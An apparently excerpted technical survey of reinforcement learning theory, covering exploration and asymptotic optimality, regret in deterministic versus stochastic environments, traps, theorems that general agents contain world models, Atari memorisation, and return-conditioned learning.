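An agent that randomises can explore forever while its probability of exploring at each step goes to zero. Suppose that in the up/down environment, the agent presses down at step t with probability t^(−1/6), independently each time. This probability is 0.1 at step one million and keeps falling, so the agent's value approaches 0.5, as strong optimality requires. The probability of six downs in a row is about 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, such runs happen infinitely often with probability 1. The proof therefore fails, since it relies on a step T after which the agent never presses down six times in a row.

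The agent must decide again at every step whether to continue a run of down presses. It then usually abandons the run after one or two presses, so its value never drops far. If it instead committed in advance, with probability 1/t, to pressing down six times, its value would drop to 0.37 at the start of every run, and this would happen infinitely often. The agent could then be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal.

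A fixed exploration schedule still fails in some environments. Suppose that from step 10¹² onwards, down gives a reward of 1 at steps 10¹², 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and so on, and nothing at other steps. The agent above presses down with probability 0.01 at the first of these steps, 0.007 at the next, and so on. These probabilities add up to about 0.03, so the agent will most likely never discover the pattern. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) likewise notes that simple random exploration has trouble in environments that change over time.

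Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, solve this by making exploration depend on what the agent still has to learn. Their agent, Inq (short for "inquisitive"), considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

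min{ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. It draws again at every step, so it completes an expedition only if it happens to choose that expedition m times in a row.

Inq's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. The expected information gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. But as long as Inq would still learn something from an expedition, it has some chance of completing it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if Inq's planning horizon does not keep growing, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

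An agent that does not randomise cannot meet this standard, even if the environment is certain to be deterministic. Whether the agent can randomise matters more for this standard than whether the environment does.

Inq can be extremely slow, and strong optimality doesn't limit how long it can take to learn. At each step, the probability of choosing a six-step expedition is at most 1/252, so the chance of choosing it six times in a row is less than 1 in 250 trillion. The agent may also take the same actions for other reasons, which makes completing the expedition more likely.

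### How fast regret grows

An agent learning in an MDP approaches the best average reward only if its regret grows more slowly than time.

Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the lowest achievable worst-case regret in deterministic and stochastic MDPs with S states and A actions, where the agent plays K episodes with a total reward of at most 1 each. In a deterministic MDP, this regret is proportional to SA, however long the agent plays. Roughly, the agent has to try each action in each state once, and each trial takes at most one episode. In a stochastic MDP, the regret is proportional to √(SAK). Up to constant factors, with 10 states and 3 actions, the deterministic regret is 30, while the stochastic regret is about 550 after 10,000 episodes and 5,500 after a million.

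An agent does not have to be told which kind of MDP it is in. Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is at most about

√(Var × SAK) + ΓSA

Here Var is the largest variance in total reward under any policy, and Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. In a deterministic MDP, Var is 0 and Γ is 1, so only SA remains. In a highly random MDP, the first term dominates and matches the best rate for stochastic MDPs. An algorithm can therefore perform well in stochastic MDPs without doing significantly worse in deterministic ones. However, Zhou and colleagues show that some earlier methods have the best rate for stochastic MDPs but learn deterministic ones more slowly than necessary.

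Some environments fall between deterministic and fully stochastic ones because movement is certain but rewards are random, as on a street map with varying traffic. Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions*, divides learning in them into two stages. The agent first takes every action once in each state to learn where it leads. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, this takes at most 300 steps. The agent then only has to estimate the rewards. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state eventually repeats a cycle of states, so the agent looks for the cycle with the highest average reward.

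Ortner's algorithm, UCYCLE, makes optimistic estimates of rewards by adding a margin to each estimate that shrinks as data accumulates. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is of order SA log T / Δ, where Δ is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. For MDPs with random transitions, the comparable bound that Ortner cites is D²S²A log T / Δ. The *diameter* D is roughly the expected number of steps to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. With 10 states and a diameter of 10, the second bound is 1,000 times the first.

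The diameter matters because an agent may need many attempts to reach the state where it can test an action. Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable if transitions are random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) cites a worst-case lower bound of order √(DSAT) for MDPs in which every state is reachable from every other. In Ortner's setting, the diameter affects only the reward lost when switching between cycles.

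An agent can lose a lot of reward by switching between cycles too often. In one of Ortner's examples, an agent earns 1/2 for each step it stays in either of two states and 0 for each move between them. The rewards are fixed, but the agent allows for the possibility that they are random. If it always goes to the state with the higher optimistic estimate, it stays for two steps, then moves because the other state's estimate now has the larger margin for error. It earns 1/3 per step on average instead of 1/2, so its regret grows in proportion to time. UCYCLE avoids this by staying in its chosen cycle for longer and longer periods.

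Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, object that Ortner's analysis uses a relaxed notion of regret. They derive a lower bound on regret for each particular environment with fixed transitions and random rewards. A reliable agent has to keep testing actions outside the best cycle often enough to rule out every other environment that looks the same from within that cycle. The number of tests grows with log T. In two cases with exact solutions, the bound resembles the one for choosing among separate levers, which suggests that learning to navigate an environment with fixed transitions need not add to long-run regret.

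The corresponding question for random transitions remained open for decades. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, derived a lower bound for all MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) then gave an algorithm that matches this bound, with regret of a constant times log T plus smaller terms. When rewards are random, long-run regret in a given environment is thus typically logarithmic whether or not transitions are also random, although random transitions change the constant.

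(This doesn't contradict the √K rate. A logarithmic bound holds for one fixed environment, and its constant can be huge if the two best policies are nearly equal. The √K rate covers the worst environment for each K.)

### Traps

All these regret rates assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the "Heaven and Hell" example, the agent chooses between two unmarked doors and cannot recover from opening the wrong one. Whichever door it opens first is the wrong one in one of the two environments, and in that environment its regret grows in proportion to time. Both environments are deterministic, so the problem arises even without chance.

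An agent can enter hell and still be asymptotically optimal, because the standard compares it with the best policy *from its current history onwards*. In hell every policy earns nothing, so the shortfall is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable for learning in environments that may contain traps.

Leike and colleagues point out that an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it tries every possible trap, since any of them could turn out to hide a large reward. Suppose that pressing down six times in a row either unlocks a reward of 1 per step or ends all reward forever, and the agent's class contains both environments. An agent that never makes the six presses falls short forever in the first environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually make them. In the second environment, it then loses a safe reward of 1/2 per step and gains nothing.

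Leike and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the environment is *recoverable*. In a recoverable environment, an agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy loses less and less, as t grows, compared with one that followed the best policy all along. They prove that in such environments, with a suitable discount function, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has regret that grows more slowly than time.

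The assumption is very demanding when γ is constant. If recovering from a mistake takes ten steps without reward, an agent with γ = 0.95 loses about 40% of its maximum remaining value, no matter how late the mistake happens. The loss shrinks over time only if the environment allows ever faster recovery, or if the agent's planning horizon grows so that ten steps matter less.

Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that first rules out every action that leads to disaster in some environment it considers possible, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. This rule protects the agent if a safe action is left, but it may also exclude the best action. At the two doors, the rule excludes both, and the agent still has to choose one. Sunehag and Hutter conclude that no agent can guarantee good outcomes in general environments.

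Determinism helps an agent that has already found a safe routine. In a deterministic MDP, an action that was safe once in a given state is always safe there, so the agent can safely repeat any cycle it has completed. If a ledge may give way at random, 100 safe crossings don't prove that the next one will be safe. Even with a 3% chance of falling on each crossing, the agent has about a 5% chance of crossing safely 100 times in a row.

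## General agents defined by the goals they can achieve

Most definitions of a general agent require it to cope with many environments. Another approach is to fix the environment and vary the goal. By this standard, a household robot that has only worked in one house is general if it can do almost any task there.

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind precisely define a general agent by the goals it can achieve. They prove that any agent that meets their definition must have learned the probabilities of its environment's responses, because we can work these out from the agent's choices. In a deterministic environment, the agent only needs to know which result follows each action, and the definition becomes a different kind of test.

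### Goals instead of rewards

The environment is an MDP without rewards, with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to be in one of certain states, or to take one of certain actions, now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal is a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

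The agent's policy takes the goal as an input, together with the history. The definition has two parameters, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest P(success) of any policy)

If δ = 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 45% of the time. If a goal is impossible, any behavior meets the requirement.

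This definition does not weight environments, so it avoids the Legg–Hutter measure's problem of choosing a reference machine. However, an agent can meet the definition in one environment and be helpless in all others.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose each state records whether an alarm is ringing and whether a door is open. To plan for any goal, the agent only has to know how likely each combination is after each action. These probabilities generally do not show whether the alarm affects the door or the door affects the alarm. If someone disconnected the alarm, the agent would need to know which one affects the other.

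### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose an agent starts in a hut near the mountain ledge. It slips with probability q each time it crosses the ledge, and it can climb back after a slip. We give it a goal with two options. It can go left and then cross the ledge ten times with at most k slips, or go right and then cross it ten times with more than k slips. Its first action commits it to one option, so we only have to watch that action to see which one it chose.

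If q = 0.3, the chance of at most two slips is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore goes right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more. We see it switch at 3, and estimate q as 3/10. (Any q between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce the same choices. More crossings give a finer estimate.)

An imperfect agent may choose the worse of two options, but only if they are nearly equal. With δ = 0.1, the worse option's chance of success must be at least 90% of the better option's. The two chances add up to 1, so the better option's chance can be at most about 53%. The point at which the agent switches can therefore move only a little.

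We can do the same for any state, action and next state. If the true probability of the transition is P, Richens and colleagues prove that their estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N attempts at the transition has depth 2N + 1, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at P = 0.5, about 0.015 at P = 0.99, and 0 at P = 0 or 1.

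For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to deep enough goals. At P = 0.5, the bound falls to 0.05 at a depth of about 220 if δ = 0.1, and about 20,000 if δ = 0.99.

The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. With the same n and δ as before, the bound at P = 0.001 is nearly 0.005, almost five times P, so the agent need not distinguish a slip that happens once in a thousand crossings from one that never happens.

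### When every result is certain

An agent may make the same choices when slips are rare as when they never happen, so the proof does not show that its choices reveal whether the environment is deterministic, despite the zero at P = 0 or 1. If slips never happen, "at most k slips" always succeeds, so any agent with δ below 1 has to choose it every time, and the estimate is exactly 0. With 50 crossings, a perfect agent bets on "no slips" as long as it has at least an even chance of 50 safe crossings. This is the case for any q up to about 1.4%, so the estimate is 0 for all of these ledges.

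The bound depends on the true P, which someone who sees only the agent's choices does not know. With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, an estimate of 0 guarantees only that P is at most 1/46, or about 2.2%. (The algorithm as printed also subtracts half a step from the estimate, so it returns 0.01 instead of 0 when P = 0. The zero in the bound applies to the version without this correction.)

If we already know that the environment is deterministic, we can learn exactly what the ledge does from the agent's choice in a single attempt. The agent goes left to bet on a safe crossing or right to bet on a slip. One bet is certain to win and the other to lose, so an agent with any δ below 1 must choose correctly. If the ledge may be random and δ = 0.99, a bet on a safe crossing shows only that q is at most about 99%.

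The failure rate also doesn't matter in a deterministic environment, because a policy that does not randomise either always achieves a given goal or never does. An agent with δ = 0.99 must therefore achieve every achievable goal, just like an agent with δ = 0.

An agent can achieve every possible goal in every deterministic environment without ever comparing probabilities. Consider a planner that knows the true dynamics but keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, as one version of FF-Replan does. If it always finds a plan when one exists, it meets the definition with δ = 0 in every deterministic environment. Now suppose each crossing of the ledge has a 0.4 probability of a slip, and the planner must bet on either no slips in ten crossings or at least one. It treats slips as impossible, so it bets on none and wins 0.6% of the time, although the other bet would win 99.4% of the time.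 The definition allows this choice only if δ is above 0.99.

### One-step goals and agents that sometimes fail

The theorem applies only to agents with goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that it fails for an agent whose only goals are to reach one of certain states at the next step. Even if this agent always takes the best action, its choices can't be used to bound any single transition probability.

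The reason is that actions can tie. If all the actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal. No list of choices can therefore rule out that the actions all have the same effects, whatever those effects are. This argument works for certain results as well as random ones, so it does not help to know that the environment is deterministic. (The choices do allow comparisons. If the agent takes the ledge instead of the road to reach a village at the next step, the ledge must be at least as likely to get it there, but we can't tell how likely that is.)

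The main theorem also assumes that the agent keeps its failure rate below δ on every goal, which few real agents would do. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents break this assumption, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most 5 possible results for each action in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them.

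A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model, which the algorithm could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, even from a flawed agent, but it does not test whether agents trained without a model acquire one. For those agents, the evidence is the theorem, from which Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This conclusion applies only to generality over goals. The theorem does not apply to AIQI, the model-free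 universal agent of Kim and Lee, because AIQI learns to pursue a single reward and does not take goals as an input.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The theorem covers only agents that do not randomise and that observe the full state. Cifuentes removes both restrictions.

An agent that randomises can avoid revealing what it knows. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets on the ledge, it succeeds half the time whatever q is. No policy succeeds more than all the time, so the agent always gets at least half of the best possible result, and its choices reveal nothing about q. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever it is clearly better, and we can estimate P from the point at which the more probable choice changes. With N attempts, the error is at most

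√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,  where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.121 at P = 0.5 and 0.049 at P = 0.99. Its last two terms do not depend on P, so it is still 0.031 at P = 0 or 1.

The estimate is −1/N at P = 0 and 1 − 1/N at P = 1. Adding 1/N makes both exact, and the proof of the general bound still works. The leftover terms therefore do not mean that randomising hides anything important about a deterministic environment. As before, an exact estimate at P = 0 would not distinguish an impossible transition from a very rare one.

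(We also have to know the probabilities with which the agent chooses. If we can only watch it act, we must put the same question to it many times.)

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds if the agent has only partial observations, even if every state looks the same. After choosing its bet, the agent can act at random. It will eventually cross the ledge ten times, since it has unlimited time, and its chance of slipping on each crossing is still q. Only the choice of bet matters, and the agent has to know q to get it right.

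Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals are about the true states, which the agent cannot see. If the goals were about observations, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because acting at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about agents that must navigate a partly hidden world.

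The original goals are also complicated to write down. "Exactly 25 slips in 50 crossings" can be met by about 126 trillion sequences, one for each order of slips and safe crossings. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, we can ask an agent to bet on one slip or on several safe crossings in a row. If q = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three safe crossings (a 34% chance) to one slip, but prefers one slip to four safe crossings (a 24% chance). From these two choices we can calculate that q is between 0.276 and 0.318.

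The error of this method shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, which is faster than the 1/√N of the original bound. However, goals that are simple to write down can be nearly impossible to achieve. The method uses runs of up to N results, and at q = 0.3 the chance of 50 safe crossings in a row is about 1 in 56 million. An agent could ignore such goals and lose almost nothing. By contrast, one of the two bets in the original method always has at least an even chance.

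### Agents that are reliable only in places

A real agent is likely to be good at some goals and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that carries out tasks on websites, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in or submitting an order. Understanding that step matters a great deal, while ignorance of pages the agent never visits hardly matters.

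The lay summary of *World Models in Pieces* states that in complex environments, no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals. The theorem behind this statement covers only agents that do not randomise, that choose from the current state and the goal alone, and that are not already optimal. For any such agent and any δ below 1, there is a goal, possibly a very deep one, at which the agent succeeds less than 1 − δ times as often as the best policy.

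Agents without memory fail much sooner than the theorem requires, even in very simple environments. Suppose the goal is to take the ledge now and the road after returning to the fork. An agent that looks only at the current state and the goal does the same thing at the fork both times, so it never succeeds, even if nothing is random, while an agent that remembers its first trip always succeeds. The original definition allows agents to remember, and the theorem does not show that agents with memory must fail.

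Small weaknesses probably still compound in agents with memory. If an agent does 99% as well as possible on each independent subgoal, it does only 37% as well as possible on a series of 100 subgoals, and 1% as well on a series of 459.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine an agent one transition at a time. They ask it to choose between making the transition exactly r times in N attempts and making it exactly r + 1 times. A perfect agent prefers r + 1 as soon as P exceeds (r + 1)/(N + 1). Asking this for every r divides the range from 0 to 1 into N + 1 equal intervals and shows which one contains P. If the agent's failure rate on these particular goals is at most δ, and δ is below 1/2, the error is at most

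(1/(1 − 2δ)) × [ 1/(2(N + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ]

We can compare the three bounds for 50 attempts and δ = 0.1:

| Result | P = 0.5 | P = 0.99 | P = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General agents contain world models* | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Cifuentes, agents that may randomise | 0.121 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Lu and colleagues, one certified transition | 0.044 | 0.013 | 0.012 |

The third bound is the smallest at P = 0.5, but the part that comes from δP(1 − P) does not shrink with more attempts. At P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the original bound becomes smaller than the third at a depth of about 500.

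Lu and colleagues call their method structural certification. To certify a transition, their algorithm checks that the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so it needs a reference value for that probability. It can test whether an agent knows something we already know about the environment, but it can't certify knowledge that goes beyond ours.

### What one optimal policy reveals

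All these methods involve questioning an agent about many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much we can learn about an agent's environment when the agent pursues only one goal. Their agent maximises a reward that depends on the state, and it follows a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. In an environment with n states (n no longer stands for depth) and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

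For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, a small part of the information about such an environment, which takes 1,900 separate probabilities to specify. But the amount is the same for every non-constant reward function, and the result applies to discounted rewards, long-run averages and, with a minor condition, totals over a fixed time.

The proof starts from complete ignorance, which Harwood and colleagues represent by a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. Given any two policies, we can swap the effects of the two actions they choose in each state where they differ. This turns every environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is optimal, without changing the volume of the set. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the environments. Ties have probability zero, because two policies can tie only if numbers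 drawn from a continuous range match exactly. Learning which policy is optimal thus narrows the possibilities to one of mⁿ equal parts, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

Deterministic environments also have probability zero under this distribution, because a transition probability drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to other distributions that treat all actions alike, but these must also spread their probability over a continuous range.

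They do not work out the case where the environment is certain to be deterministic, but we can do so for a small example. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and only one state gives a reward. Each action in each state leads to one of the two states, which makes 16 deterministic environments. Assume that these are equally likely, that the agent can start in either state, and that it breaks ties at random. The formula would give 2 log₂ 2 = 2 bits.

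In each state, the best action is the one that leads to the rewarded state. Half the time, only one action leads there, and we can tell which from the optimal policy. The other half of the time, both actions lead to the same state, so the agent picks one at random and we learn nothing from its choice. If we don't know the environment, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the agent's action in each state, because both actions are equally likely. Knowing the environment reduces this to half a bit on average. We therefore learn half a bit about the environment from each state's action, or 1 bit in total instead of 2.

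Other assumptions also give less than 2 bits. If we know that the agent always takes the first action in a tie, we learn roughly 1.62 bits. If it breaks ties at random but always starts in the rewarded state, we learn only 0.625 bits, because in many cases it never visits the other state, so its choice there makes no difference.

A tiny amount of randomness restores the full 2 bits. Suppose each of the 16 environments has its probabilities shifted slightly away from 0 and 1 by random amounts that treat both actions alike. Exact ties then disappear, and an optimal agent has to choose the better action even if it is better by perhaps one part in a billion. We can therefore learn which action is better from the agent's choice. The extra bit is real information, but an agent that ignored it would lose almost no reward and would still be very nearly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal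 agents for future work. Until someone extends the result to them, we can learn little from it about how much an agent needs to know to do well.

### Information and structure

Harwood and colleagues connect their question to the *agent-like structure problem*, which is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure. This structure is roughly a model of the world, a representation of what the agent values, and a planner that uses both to choose actions.

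The theorems above concern only the first of these parts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history would meet their definition, and we could extract the transition probabilities from its entries, although it never predicts anything.

Researchers working on the structure problem hope to exclude such tables by limiting the length of the agent's program. A table needs a row for every possible history, so it grows exponentially with time, while a planner's program can stay short. The researchers have not yet stated an exact conjecture and have left open, among other things, whether the agent and its environment follow deterministic or probabilistic rules.

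This choice could matter, because a short program without a model can do very well in a narrow class of deterministic environments. In a maze without loops, for example, an agent that follows the left-hand wall always finds the exit. The class would have to be varied enough that such shortcuts fail. Some of them, such as fixed plans, would fail in random environments.

Older results in decision theory are also meant to show that agents contain models. Leonard Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs and maximised expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that these beliefs may have nothing to do with the true environment. One may even be able to attribute beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own method recovers the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the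 true environment. If we assume instead that it would succeed in the world as it believes it to be, the same algorithm recovers its beliefs, whether or not they are correct.

Richens and colleagues are more critical of the *good regulator theorem*, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970 and known for the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state. But the policy may assign the same action to every state, and then it contains no information about them. When the starting state is known and the environment is deterministic, the entropy is zero under any deterministic policy, so an agent that repeats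 one action forever counts as a perfect regulator.

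## Learning systems and tests that assume determinism

A program that repeats a fixed list of actions can also do well on a practical test of general agents. The Arcade Learning Environment, introduced in 2013, runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. An agent is supposed to do well in as many games as possible without game-specific information. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the console had no source of randomness and that each game always started from the same state, so the same sequence of joystick moves led to the same score every time.

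### Memorising Atari games

A program called the Brute exploits this. It stores everything it has tried as a tree of histories. Because the environment is deterministic, one attempt is enough to learn what an action does after a given history. The Brute finds the best route through the tree and replays it, without needing to interpret the screen. It occasionally takes a random action in case there is a better route.

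In 2015, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions" to the test. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns the values of actions from the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 games in 50 million frames of training.

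| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

If a memorised plan changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3 trillion. The version of the Brute in this experiment could estimate probabilities, but its tree now branched at almost every frame, so it rarely encountered the same history twice. DQN chooses its action from the latest few frames, so a short delay makes little difference to it.

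Even in the deterministic version, the Brute beat DQN in only two of the five games, so memorising was not always enough. But a high score there did not show whether an agent could respond to what it saw.

Other researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by varying the start of the game, for example with a random number of idle moves. Machado and colleagues object that the game is still deterministic after the start, and that methods like the Brute still perform well. An agent can memorise one plan for each starting position. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect at all. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game but leave the agent time to correct itself. For example, one wrong move in Q\*bert can send the character off a pyramid, but the agent can cancel the move before the character reaches the edge.

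### Imitating lucky histories

Deterministic tests also hid a flaw in return-conditioned learning. The best-known example of this approach is the Decision Transformer, from 2021, which uses the same type of neural network as language models. It learns from recorded histories to predict the next action, given what has happened so far and the total reward still to come. To use it, we specify a high total reward and take the action it predicts. This policy imitates what earlier agents did when they got that total.

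Suppose the records contain many trips over the mountain, some by the ledge and some by the road, and we ask for a reward of 10. Only ledge trips have produced a reward of 10, so the policy takes the ledge at any q below 1. At q = 0.99, its average reward is 0.1, compared with 7 for the road.

More data would not help, as we can see from a formula that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive for unlimited data:

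π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the total we ask for, β is the policy that produced the records, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that g followed action a in state s. For the road, P(10 | s, a) is zero. We could ask for 7 instead, but then the policy would take the road even if the ledge always held. We also can't ask for the best achievable average, which is 8 at q = 0.2, because no trip in the records has that total.

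Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under two main conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has one usual result and anything else happens with probability at most ε. The target must also be common in the records. If a fraction α of them reach it, each reward is between 0 and 1, and there are H steps, then the policy's expected total falls short of the target by at most

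ε(1/α + 2)H²

We can apply this bound to the mountain by dividing the rewards by 10 and assuming that half of the recorded trips took the ledge. At q = 0.01, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.495, so the shortfall is at most 0.04. At q = 0.99, a slip is almost certain, so the environment is just as close to deterministic and ε is still 0.01. But α is now only 0.005, which raises the bound to about 2. The shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so near-determinism alone is not enough for the bound to guarantee a small shortfall.

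Sometimes no target reward leads the policy to choose well. In another of their examples, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ε, and a bad action does so with probability ε. The good action makes up a fraction ε of the records. Rewards of 1 therefore come equally often from each action, so a policy conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses each action half the time. With ε = 0.01, it averages 0.5 instead of 0.99. The only other reward in the records is 0, and conditioning on that gives a lower average.

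The method can be impractical even in a fully deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment with four states in which it needs around 10^(H/2) recorded histories, or ten billion for H = 20. The method learns from the totals of whole histories, and in general it cannot join the good beginning of one to the good ending of another. Methods based on the Bellman equation can do this, so they only need records that cover the individual transitions.

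Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem in three random games. In the simplest, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and two gambles. One gamble wins 1 half the time but has an average reward of −2.5. The records come from an agent that chose at random, so this gamble accounts for a third of the histories with a reward of 1. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore chooses this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

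The other games were Connect Four, against an opponent that neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's best average on Connect Four as 0.2, which doesn't match the paper's table. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 250,000.

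CQL is a conventional method that learns the values of actions. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' fix for return-conditioned learning. It groups the recorded histories so that knowing a history's group does not help predict the environment's random responses, then replaces each history's total with its group's average. On the mountain, every trip by the ledge would be labelled 10(1 − q) and every trip by the road 7, so asking for the highest label gives the right choice at any q.

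Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reliably achieves a goal if and only if learning that a history achieved the goal does not change the probabilities of the environment's responses in that history. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment, which is why the usual tests (Atari games and simulated robots) did not reveal the problem. ESPER has its own weaknesses, because it has to learn a fairly good model of the environment and its training can be sensitive to the settings. Researchers are still working on the basic method, for example in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025).

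### Planning as inference

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains a way of planning that is affected by a similar optimism. We attach to each step an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", with a probability proportional to exp(reward). We then assume that all these events occurred and calculate which actions the agent most likely took.

In a deterministic environment, this gives an action the value r(s, a) + V(s′), as in the Bellman equation, although V is a softened maximum over actions. In a stochastic environment, the value becomes

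Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

The exponential gives the best outcomes far more weight than their probabilities justify. At q = 0.9, the ledge's value is log(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9e⁰), or about 7.7, compared with 7 for the road. The resulting policy takes the ledge two thirds of the time, although the ledge's average reward is only 1. It takes the ledge more often than the road for q up to 0.95.

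The error arises because supposing that everything went well changes the probabilities of both the actions and the environment's responses. If the agent took the ledge at q = 0.9 and the step was "optimal", the crossing was safe with probability 99.96%. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics. Keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and inferring only the policy corrects the error. The formula then takes the ordinary average of V(s′), and the policy takes the ledge 0.25% of the time.

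For a single choice, the uncorrected formula ranks actions by their expected exp(reward). This ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it is very risk-seeking and depends on the unit of reward. If we divide the rewards by 10, the policy favours the ledge only up to q = 0.41. If the ledge always held, the new unit would make the policy more random, but the policy would still favour the ledge.

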